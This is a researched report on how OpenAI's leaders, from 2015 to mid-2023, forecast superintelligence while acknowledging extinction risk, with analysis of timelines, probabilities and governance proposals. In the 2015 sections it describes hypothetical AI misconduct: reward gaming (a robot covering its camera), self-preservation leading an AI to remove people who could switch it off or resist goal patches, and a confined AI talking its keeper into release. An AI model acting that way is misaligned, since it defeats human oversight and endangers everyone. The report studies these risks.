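# How OpenAI's leaders have predicted superintelligence while acknowledging that it could cause human extinction, 2015 to 2026

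## The speakers, the terms and the parts of a statement

The leaders of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, are trying to build AI far smarter than people. They have said since 2015 that such AI could end humanity, and since 2023 that it may exist within years.

A person can predict superintelligence and acknowledge that it could cause human extinction without obvious contradiction. How well the two claims fit together depends on details that short quotations usually omit, such as the speaker's position at the time, what he or she meant by "AGI" or "existential", and whether the speaker attached a probability to "could".

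### Who speaks for OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a research organisation. Infobae's *Quiénes son Sam Altman y Greg Brockman* (2026) lists Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba among the founders. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they were motivated partly by fear that a very capable AI might escape human control, and they thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy place to build one than Google's laboratory, which was then the leading one.

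Altman ran the startup investor Y Combinator until 2019, when he became OpenAI's chief executive. He has held the post since, apart from five days in November 2023 after the board removed him. Brockman told Stratechery in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he had been chief technology officer at the payments company Stripe, then at OpenAI, before becoming OpenAI's president. He was still president in December 2026, when Mint's article *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reported on his memo to staff about revenue.

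Sutskever was chief scientist until 14 May 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced his departure and gave the post to Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki had led research projects there since 2017 and had directed the development of the language model GPT-4. He was still chief scientist in November 2026, when Kahn (2026) wrote about Pachocki's proposal for slowing AI development in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*. Mira Murati was chief technology officer at the time of the handover, according to Inc. Arabia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever Is Officially Leaving* (2024). Jan Leike, a safety researcher, left the same week as Sutskever and complained publicly about how the company treated safety.

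The dates matter because a founder can keep talking about AI long after leaving. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023 but had left by 2025, so a warning he gave in 2025 did not come from an OpenAI leader. Musk has no role at the company either, although his estimates of the danger often appear beside Altman's name.

### Posts, documents, testimony and interviews

Company documents bind OpenAI more than its leaders' passing remarks do, though outsiders can seldom enforce them. The Charter, OpenAI's founding statement of strategy from 2018, makes an unusually definite promise that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Most later documents lack a condition that is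 as easy to check. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected the company's operating principles to change and promised only to be open about when, how and why.

Where a sentence was published is a poor guide to whose commitment it expresses. *Our principles* is on the company's website under Altman's name alone, yet he wrote it as "we". Brockman and Sutskever explained the company's mission in *The OpenAI Mission*, which they published on Brockman's personal blog the day OpenAI announced a new legal structure.

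Two texts from 30 November 2026 show why a company document is better evidence of OpenAI's commitments than a personal post. In *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and Brockman, OpenAI said that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it, and called this a commitment that every leading laboratory should be willing to make. Altman discussed the same proposal for limits more loosely in a post on X that day, which NDTV Profit printed in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). He called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, and said that he loved technological acceleration but loved people more.

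A witness who knowingly lies to a legislature or a court risks prosecution, so testimony is fairly good evidence of what a speaker was willing to defend. It does not commit the company to any action.

Speakers commit themselves least in interviews, which supply many of the best-known quotations. Shin (2023) collected several of Altman's remarks for Fortune, including his description of the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". She also repeated his older line that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", with great companies in the meantime. Shin judged that line to be at least partly a joke, so it would be a mistake to list it as an estimate, even though it literally means that catastrophe is more likely than not.

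### What the words mean

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches or outperforms people at most economically valuable work. This is close to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has noted that definitions vary. Its survey of the term covers definitions ranging from a 1997 usage in international security to a five-level scale from Google DeepMind.

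OpenAI's own definitions of AGI also vary, and a system could meet one years before it met another. Brockman and Sutskever wrote "automated" where the Charter has "highly autonomous", which lowers the bar a little. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI dropped the reference to work and spoke of systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft kept the test of valuable work and added that the systems must generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors.

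By September 2026, where AGI begins had become a matter of personal judgment. Brockman had greeted the company's model Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". In *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an interview published by Fortune, Altman accepted the definition based on valuable work but said that too much attention to the exact line makes people lose sight of how capable the models have become. He may be right, but a statement about when AGI arrives is still hard to score unless the speaker has said which definition they are using.

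Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. In 2015 Altman called it "superhuman machine intelligence". In May 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described it in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, an outside explanation, says the lead over people might lie in generality, quality or speed. So a machine that thinks no better than a good engineer but does a year's work in an afternoon is a borderline case. In its November 2026 text, OpenAI treated superintelligence as a matter of degree and asked how far above people it should be allowed to go.

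Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. The two are distinct but easily confused, because a badly aligned system is the most familiar way to lose control. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists alignment and control separately, asking for systems "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". According to the November 2026 statement, the distinction is needed because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

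Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all people. Existential risk also includes any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which everyone lives but people can never regain control of decisions from machines. Catastrophic risk is broader still, and includes events such as a pandemic that kills a hundred million people but leaves humanity's long-term prospects largely intact. OpenAI's leaders use all three terms, and a statement that mentions existential risk is not necessarily about extinction.

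P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives a P(doom) of 10% to 20% for Musk and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic. It gives no figure for Altman, and OpenAI's leaders have at times refused to state one.

### Four questions to ask of a statement

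A typical statement on this subject mixes a forecast, a warning and a promise in one paragraph. Four questions pull them apart.

1. When does the speaker expect superintelligence?
2. What worst case does the speaker admit?
3. How much confidence does the speaker express?
4. Does the speaker give a probability?

*Governance of superintelligence* is a good test case because it is short and three of the leaders signed it. In the part about arrival, OpenAI called it "conceivable" that within ten years, so by May 2033, AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. That sentence does not contain the word "superintelligence", and its description could fit a large number of AGI-level systems running in parallel, which is less than the "dramatically more capable" systems that the same text warns about. The prediction therefore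 matches superintelligence only loosely, though most readers will take the ten years as its date, given the title.

"Governance of superintelligence" describes the worst case as "the possibility of existential risk" and cites nuclear energy and synthetic biology as comparisons. It does not mention extinction. It expresses more confidence in the benefits than in the date or the danger. The growth in the economy and in the quality of life "will be astonishing", whereas the arrival of superintelligence is "conceivable" and the danger is a "possibility". It gives no probabilities.

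Date and confidence need separate questions because a speaker can name an earlier date with less confidence or a later one with more. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models persuaded him that "we will" see machines meaningfully smarter than ourselves "in our lifetime", a firm claim about a window of several decades. "Conceivable within ten years" is a weak claim about a short window, so neither forecast is simply bolder than the other. Some dated forecasts are about something other than superintelligence. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own staff, which does not directly predict machines that outclass people in every field.

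Statements about the worst case can also leave its likelihood unclear. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said that it would "operate as if these risks are existential", a policy someone could adopt while thinking the risk small. The same essay says that "Success is far from guaranteed", which would be true if the chance of success were 30% and arguably still true at 90%. After Leike's departure, Altman and Brockman replied to him in a joint statement, printed in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI. With that phrase they acknowledged that they had no proven method, but did not indicate how likely the worst case was.

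### Two factors in one probability

The fourth question has some arithmetic behind it. Superintelligence cannot kill anyone before it exists, so every future in which it has caused extinction by some year T is also a future in which it arrived by T. The ordinary rule for conditional probability (the chance of one event if another occurs) then gives:

P(extinction from superintelligence by year T) = P(superintelligence by T) × P(extinction by T, given superintelligence by T)

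An arrival claim is about the first factor. The second factor is the conditional risk, which is how likely the worst case is if superintelligence is built.

Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that superintelligence will exist by a certain year. If the conditional risk is 0.5%, the total is 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004, or 0.4%. If the conditional risk is 50%, the total is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%, which is a hundred times higher for the same arrival estimate. The 80% only sets an upper limit on the total. A leader who says that superintelligence is very probably near has therefore said almost nothing about how likely extinction is. Saying that extinction is possible means only that neither factor is zero.

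The same reasoning applies to changes over time. If a speaker's estimated chance that superintelligence arrives by a fixed year rises from 40% to 80% and the conditional risk stays the same, the total risk doubles. But the total may not rise if the speaker has also become more confident in the safety methods, so earlier predicted dates alone do not show that a person has become more worried.

The formula excludes harm from weaker systems, such as the models that Altman fears could make it easier to create a new pathogen. Because T appears in both factors, it also excludes a superintelligence that arrives one year before T and causes extinction three years later. A total for 2035 can therefore be low merely because superintelligence would arrive too shortly before then to have had much time to cause extinction.

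It also shows why a p(doom) figure is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a person says "10%" and thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving by the relevant year. If the 10% is conditional on superintelligence, the total risk is 2%. If the 10% is the total risk, the person believes that superintelligence, if built, has a 50% chance of killing everyone. The figures that Shontell printed for Musk and Amodei include neither a condition nor a year.

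## 2015 to 2022: warnings of extinction with no date attached

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote two posts on his personal blog explaining in detail how AI could kill everyone. He was running Y Combinator at the time. He had planned to write only about regulation, but after showing drafts to a few people, he decided he had to explain the danger first. He thanked seven readers by name, "especially" Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

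### How a machine could kill everyone without hating anyone

In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He ranked it first because of how much it could destroy. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. His "probably" applies to the ranking, so someone could agree that superintelligence is the likeliest way for humanity to end and still think that humanity will probably survive.

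Altman's explanation begins with the "fitness function", a measure of success that machine learning developers usually give a program to maximize. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had learned that programs often do this in ways nobody predicted. For example, a cleaning robot scored on how little dirt its camera sees could get a high score by covering the camera.

The result is funny when the program is weak, but a very capable program is dangerous because most goals could be pursued using resources that people are using. A machine indifferent to people might wipe them out while working on something else. Altman compared this to washing our hands, which we do without ill will towards the bacteria.

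Altman expected that somebody would eventually tell a program to survive and reproduce. Even if nobody did, survival would be a useful subgoal of many other goals, since a program cannot finish its task once it is switched off. A program with a harmless aim could therefore have a reason to get rid of the people who might switch it off.

Altman described progress in machine intelligence as a "double exponential function". An ordinary exponential such as 2^t doubles at every step, giving 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, while a double exponential such as 2^(2^t) squares the previous value, giving 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion. He wrote that human-written programs and computing power were improving exponentially and that self-improving software would do so too, but multiplying exponentials together only produces a faster exponential. In a double exponential, the growth rate itself grows exponentially,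 as it might if each version of a program were better than the last at improving programs. Altman presumably meant this, because he expected that progress might look slow and then "go vertical". He also allowed that it might be so gradual that people would barely notice.

Altman said little about why people could not correct a misbehaving machine. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critique that appeared just after OpenAI's launch, offers an explanation. When Google Maps tells drivers to go off a cliff, Google patches the program. An AI more powerful than its makers might not have to accept a patch, and might act to prevent one, because changing its goals would interfere with achieving its current ones. Testing the AI while it was weak would be of limited help, since a superhuman system has many more ways to cause trouble than one about as intelligent as a cow.

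Altman wrote that humanity's survival "may not be possible". He suggested an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations: perhaps biological life always ends up creating machine intelligence, which destroys it and then makes itself undetectable. He called this one of his four favourite explanations, so he was not endorsing it, but taken at face value it would make extinction almost certain. In the rest of the post, he reasons from how optimisation works and draws analogies from hygiene and evolution. This makes extinction easy to picture but gives readers almost no basis for estimating how likely it is.

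### Why he would not name a date

Altman was much less definite about timing. He thought superintelligence was very likely at some point but found it extremely hard to say when. Most people in the field felt that it was many years away, and he agreed that it was "probably still somewhat far away". But because software might improve itself, he found it hard to hold a strong opinion on whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He also thought people understood so little about human intelligence that researchers could be completely off track or "one algorithm away".

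In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman gave what looks like a firmer answer, "probably still decades away". In a footnote, he told readers that they could make their own guess by assuming that a brain has about 100 trillion synapses (the connections between nerve cells) and that the average cell fires five times a second, then working out when a computer could simulate that. His figures imply 100 trillion × 5 = 500 trillion signals a second, but he did not say how many calculations it takes to simulate one signal. If a reader's estimate of that number is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the answer moves by about ten doublings of computing power, or twenty years at one doubling every two years. Altman also thought that unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) was probably critical and still weak, so better hardware alone would probably not be enough.

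At the end of *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman complained that many people think superintelligence would be very dangerous but also think that it will never happen or is "definitely very far off". He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He objected to their certainty and the comfort they took from it, although he too thought superintelligence was probably far off.

Altman could hold both views because his account of the danger concerns only what could happen if superintelligence is built, whenever that is. A machine whose goals require the resources people are using would be as dangerous in 2115 as in 2025. A later date would give people longer to prepare, which is why he wanted intensive safety research to start at once.

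Altman made a similar point as a joke in *Technology predictions*, which lists confident forecasts that failed, including Wilbur Wright's admission that in 1901 he had told his brother that man would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. The last entry is "Superhuman machine intelligence is prima facie ridiculous", which Altman credited to "Many otherwise smart people, 2015". He also mocked overconfident enthusiasts, with an entry about people who were sure that Bitcoin would reach $10,000 by the end of 2014. The list is weak evidence, because anyone could compile sceptical forecasts that came true, and Altman himself warned that some of the quotations were probably apocryphal.

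### The regulation he asked for

The second post proposes regulation. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) reported on 6 March that Altman had often found technology over-regulated but made an exception where "the survival of humanity is in question". He wanted the United States and every other government to regulate the development of superintelligence. He thought the US would need a new agency because the existing government had lost the trust of technology companies. Regulators, in his view, would have to deal both with people who misused the machines and with accidents in which a machine acted unpredictably.

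Altman set out five measures:

1. Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a superintelligence or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how.
2. Beyond a certain checkpoint, developers would have to take precautions. They might have to work on computers with no network connection, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
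3. The first superintelligence would have to run under built-in rules. It could not harm humanity, it should detect other superintelligences under development without acting against them, and it should otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. Groups that complied would receive plenty of research funding, especially for safety work.
5. Governments would develop a longer-term plan for a safe and happy life alongside superintelligence.

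He expected the precautions to catch little more than accidental errors, because people would always be the weak link, and he pointed to thought experiments in which a confined AI persuades its keeper to let it out. He also admitted that nobody knew how to implement the built-in rules. Those rules would remove most of the reason for building the machine, since a system with no effect on the world cannot cure a disease. They make more sense as a way to gain time than as a design for a useful product.

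Altman also wrote that superintelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but added that "in my opinion it is not the default case." He was no more specific about the odds in either post.

### "Great companies"

Altman made his remark about great companies before the end of the world the same year, when Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice-president of engineering, interviewed him on stage at the company's Open Air 2015 conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported it the same day for Business Insider in a list of Altman's "most choice thoughts". The headline was about a bubble in the economy. Altman also explained why people would rather live near a coal plant than a nuclear one, and why it is a bad sign when co-founders fight during their Y Combinator interview.

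The setting was light and the sentence reads like a punchline, but Weinberger then reported more serious remarks. Altman said that if he were Barack Obama, he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, covered the story on 6 June for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. He thought Altman "didn't pull any punches", and calculated that $100 billion was about ten thousand times the size of the institute's own grant programme.

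Taken literally, the line goes further than the blog posts, although Altman's view that a good outcome is "not the default case" is fairly close to it. It seems most likely that he was exaggerating a worry he really had. *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured the line on TechRadar eleven years later, outside its original context.

### The email to Musk and the argument from inevitability

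At about the time of the conference, Altman was privately proposing to build the technology himself. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to be developed anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the staff would earn startup-like pay if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through the court case between the two men, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* reported. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it in full.

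The email contains an argument for building superintelligence despite the danger. Many groups have strong reasons to build very capable AI, and computing power keeps getting cheaper. To prevent superintelligence, someone would have to stop all of these groups permanently. If nobody can, a careful group that stays out prevents nothing and only gives up its own chance to build the first superintelligence. Altman had argued in March that the nature of the first one would matter a great deal, so a careful group should enter the field and try to lead it. The greater the danger, the more it matters whether the winner is careful, so fear of extinction becomes a reason to build. Someone who accepts this reasoning can believe everything in the two blog posts and start a laboratory without contradicting himself.

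Altman gave no argument for "almost definitely not", though a lot depends on it. He had also written on his blog that a little regulation would hardly make American companies lose their "huge head start". If their lead was that big, they could at least have slowed down, even if nobody could have stopped AI for good.

On 24 June Altman sent Musk a plan for a laboratory that would start with seven to ten researchers and a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Its mission was "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk had evidently been discussing an open letter on regulation. Altman now thought it best to release the letter after the laboratory was under way, when he suspected more people would support it, and Musk agreed. In March, with no laboratory in view, Altman had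 asked for rules. He still supported regulation in June, having already promised that the project would "aggressively support all regulation", but he now wanted to start the laboratory first.

### The launch

OpenAI's launch announcement of 11 December 2015, which Brockman and Sutskever wrote, was much milder than its co-chair's blog and did not mention extinction. OpenAI (2015) said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", and just as hard to imagine how much it could help. It called the arrival of human-level AI "hard to predict" and said that when it came, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

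The emails suggest that recruitment shaped the announcement. *OpenAI Email Archives* includes a note from November in which Brockman said he would be comfortable with a stronger message but thought it most important to appeal to researchers, at least those he wanted to hire. Musk wrote three days before the launch that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". An organisation recruiting engineers has an obvious reason not to dwell on the chance that their work will kill everyone. This makes the announcement a poor guide to what the founders privately feared, though it does not prove that anyone cut a passage about extinction.

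The word "safely" in OpenAI's launch announcement has attracted suspicion because it is missing from the version now on OpenAI's website. Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reproduced the announcement on launch day with a sentence saying that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". Slate Star Codex quoted the sentence without "safely" six days after the launch, so the difference is not evidence of a later retreat. Either OpenAI changed the sentence almost immediately or two wordings were in circulation from the start.

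In an interview at OpenAI's launch, quoted by Slate Star Codex, the journalist Steven Levy asked Altman whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman replied, "I expect that it will", and gave no date. He feared a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else, and thought it much safer to have many AIs that could restrain the occasional bad actor. Slate Star Codex objected that if nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who owns it, and having several does not help.

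### Does another laboratory make the race faster?

The argument from inevitability concerns who builds superintelligence first, but a new laboratory may also change when it is built. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* presents this objection using the example of DeepMind, Google's laboratory. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could take its time and check its work before doing anything really dangerous. That became harder once OpenAI was a credible close competitor. A team that fears its rival will be reckless may skip some safety steps to finish first, and the rival, seeing it rush, may then do the same. A person can make this objection while accepting that superintelligence is inevitable, since it requires only that the lost years would have been useful for safety work.

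Slate Star Codex added that OpenAI's plan to publish its research would help the wrong people. In its hypothetical example, Dr Good tests his AI for as long as necessary, while Dr Amoral skips the tests and so finishes first if the two are otherwise evenly matched. If Dr Good publishes his findings, Dr Amoral can use them too. The essay said that conversations with people in the field gave the impression that competition was already heating up, and that OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation".

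The founders were competing with DeepMind for staff from the first day. On the morning of the launch, according to *OpenAI Email Archives*, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole staff, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that they would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". The emails do not show whether DeepMind took fewer precautions because of this competition, and nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI. Nor did anyone in these exchanges try to estimate whether the benefit of OpenAI's extra care would outweigh the time lost.

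The founders saw the criticism in January 2016, when an unnamed correspondent sent Musk a link to the Slate Star Codex essay and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied only "Yup". Weeks earlier, Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

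Sutskever's answer deals with the danger of publishing but not the danger of developing AI too quickly, which OpenAI addressed in its Charter. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter on 10 April 2018. OpenAI wrote that it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". To prevent this, it promised to stop competing with a like-minded project and help it instead.

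That promise is a serious reply to the objection, because two rivals that join forces no longer have a reason to hurry each other. But it leaves OpenAI a good deal of discretion. OpenAI would have to judge for itself whether the other project shared its values and cared enough about safety, and would settle the details case by case. The typical trigger would come late, when the other project was perhaps two years from success. Until then, according to the same document, OpenAI had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The trigger also has no calendar date, and it depends on another project's chance of building AGI, not on the chance of disaster.

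### A best case that is also strange

Four months before the Charter, Altman described a possible good outcome in a post on his blog, *The merge*. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so the "best-case scenario" is probably for people and machines to become one team. Otherwise, he wrote, humanity might be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system.) He was vague about the method, suggesting that people might plug electrodes into their brains or "become really close friends with a chatbot". In March 2015 he had already called some kind of merge the most optimistic version of living with superintelligence.

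Altman thought the merge had already begun. Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* on 7 December, the day Altman's essay appeared. He was fairly convinced that the merge had not begun, and he pointed out that Altman was assuming "the machines will want to bring us with them". This is a good point because Altman had expected in his 2015 posts that machines would be indifferent to people. Indifferent machines would have no reason to accept a merger unless people had already learned how to give them other goals.

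Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, written in 2026, calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist". It argues that people who uploaded their minds to computers would no longer be human, so even his good outcome would end the species. It draws on a 2016 interview in which he told The New Yorker that without a merge "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us", and said he would love to upload his own brain. The charge has some force against uploading, if a digital copy does not count as a surviving person. It does not fit a merge that consists of friendship with a chatbot, which kills nobody, and Altman presented humanity's fading away as the thing to avoid. His best case was clearly not one in which people stay as they are and superintelligent machines serve them.

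### Private dates and public silence

Sutskever, one of the founders, was more willing to give a timeline in private. In July 2017 he sent Musk and Brockman a memo called "The business of building AGI", which *OpenAI Email Archives* also includes. "In as little as four years", he wrote, each overnight experiment might use so much computing power that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", provided they had the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take two to four more years of experiments. Counting from the memo, the computing power could arrive in 2021 and AGI between 2023 and 2025.

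The dates are rough, despite the arithmetic. "As little as" marks the early end of a range, and Sutskever said in the same memo that several key ideas were still missing. He was also asking for money to expand OpenAI's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. His prediction that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years was wrong. Still, the memo shows that OpenAI's research director thought AGI might be less than a decade away, when the company had told the public only that the date was hard to predict. Altman did not publicly suggest that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away until 2024.

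The four questions get very uneven answers in the public statements of 2015 to 2018. Altman's worst case was the death of every human, while OpenAI warned only of damage to society in its launch announcement. Altman was confident that superintelligence would come eventually, but he thought it could take anywhere from ten years to a hundred, and he was unsure whether anyone would survive it. He gave no probability of extinction, unless his joke at the Airbnb conference counts.

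## January to June 2023: the public warnings and the extinction statement

*Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reports that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and had a million users within days. Between January and June 2023, Altman warned investors, senators and the general public about AI, using different words for each audience.

### "Lights out for all of us"

Altman made his best-known remark on 12 January, when an audience member at a venture-capital event in San Francisco asked for his best and worst cases for AI. In StrictlyVC's *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview (2023/01/19)* (2023), a machine transcript of the event, he says the bad case is "lights out for all of us" and that this is important to mention. He spends most of his answer on the best case, imagining people using AI to discover more in one year than humanity has in 70,000, send probes across the whole universe and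 create enough abundance for everyone to live their best lives. He says the good case is "so unbelievably good that you sound like a really crazy person" when you describe it.

He then said that in the short term he was more worried about accidental misuse, in which someone gets hold of a very powerful system. He broke off to say that an AI would not wake up and decide to be evil, and that traditional AI safety thinkers reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like.

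This was an odd complaint from Altman, whose *Machine intelligence, part 1* describes a machine that kills everyone without malice while pursuing a harmless aim. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety* accused him of "inventing a guy to be mad at". Another agreed with him that misuse would do more of the harm in the short term, but thought that period could be quite brief.

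Bove wrote that Altman considered the future of AI "a toss-up", which literally means even odds of disaster, but Altman had described two outcomes without saying how likely either was. Bove also printed "the worst case" where the transcript has "the bad case". A worst case is the extreme of a range, whereas a good case and a bad case can sound like the only two possibilities. Altman was asked about the worst case, so that is probably what he meant.

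The next questioner asked how far away AGI was. Altman said that the question became harder to answer as AGI came closer, because its arrival would be blurrier and more gradual than people expected. He described a two-by-two grid in which "takeoff", AI's progress from roughly human abilities to far greater ones, could begin after a short or long time and proceed slowly or quickly. He thought the world was heading for a short timeline and a slow takeoff, which he also considered the safest combination.

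A slow takeoff might be safer because people would have longer to notice and correct problems. Altman did not explain why it would be safer for the takeoff to start soon, which surprised some commenters on LessWrong. One guessed he feared that a long delay would let China overtake the West and that China would care even less about safety. Another suggested that nobody could do Altman's job without believing something of the kind. His claim that an earlier arrival would lower the conditional risk is much stronger than the claim that superintelligence is near.

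### Learning by releasing

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February, OpenAI promised to operate as if the risks of AGI were existential. It also said that, because the benefits of AGI would be so great, it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever".

Large benefits are a reason not to want to stop, but they make stopping impossible only if they tempt so many groups that nobody can restrain them all. That claim is also about stopping forever, and someone can reject a permanent ban and still favour a pause of several years. OpenAI itself thought that the leading developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It wanted outside audits before new releases, perhaps independent reviews before training began, and public standards for when a developer should stop a training run.

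The essay's main safety method is iterative deployment. OpenAI would release a system while the stakes were fairly low, watch how people used and misused it, and correct it before releasing a stronger one. Governments and the public would have time to adapt between releases. This was meant to avoid "one shot to get it right" scenarios, in which the first powerful AI that anyone encounters is one that people must get right. OpenAI added that planning "in a vacuum" was very difficult because most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong.

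Altman's experience offers some support for this. He said in January that the model for ChatGPT had been available to developers for about ten months before ChatGPT came out, and that he still did not know why ChatGPT had surprised people so much. If OpenAI could not predict how the public would respond to a model that was already on sale, it was unlikely to predict the effects of a new one without releasing it.

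But the method only works for failures that people can notice and repair. People can't learn from a failure that kills everyone, so they have to learn about that kind of failure from weaker systems, which may not fail in the same way. Engineers who stop a chatbot from inventing facts may learn little about whether a far more capable system would resist being switched off.

A series of safe releases is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Even if every release carried a 10% chance of an unrecoverable disaster, a company would have about a 39% chance (0.9^9) of getting through nine releases without one. The danger would presumably be greatest in the latest and most capable systems, so the record of earlier releases would be even weaker evidence.

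OpenAI responded to such worries by saying that safety and capability advance together, and that its best safety work had come from its most capable models. One commenter on LessWrong objected that what matters is how safe a system is by the time it reaches a given level of capability. The commenter argued that weak systems were never going to kill anyone, so making them smarter sooner does not help. Another commenter put the chance that worries about alignment were "totally overblown" at about 50%, but was still more worried about Altman than about the most confident pessimists, because if Altman was wrong, the mistake could permanently disempower humanity.

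Almost anyone would consider it worse to develop AI in secret and then release one enormous system than to release systems gradually, but a developer could also study a model without launching it publicly. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic had trained a chatbot very similar to ChatGPT and used it for research with almost no publicity. Another blamed ChatGPT for making Google compete harder and drawing billions of dollars into rival projects. OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might make it change its plans significantly, but did not say how it would recognise that this had happened.

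In June, Altman told an audience at an Economic Times event that he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that "we already have done something really bad" by launching ChatGPT, Shin reported. He said there might be something hard and complicated in the system that OpenAI had not understood and had already set off. If that were true, a release meant to teach people about AI while mistakes still did little harm would have been an irreversible mistake.

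### What Altman told the Senate

On 16 May Altman testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. The other witnesses were Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

Asked about his worst fears, Altman told the senators that "we, the field, the technology industry" would "cause significant harm to the world". Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* quotes him as adding that this could happen in many ways and was "why we started the company". He said that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and that OpenAI wanted to be vocal about this and work with the government to prevent it.

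"Significant harm to the world" could mean extinction, but also a financial crisis. Altman did not mention extinction in this answer, although he had warned of it in 2015 and had spoken of "lights out" four months before the hearing. Some of the harms he described were much nearer. According to Shin, he told the senators that AI could produce "one-on-one interactive disinformation", which worried him because an election was due the following year. He also said that people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared" of what it was making.

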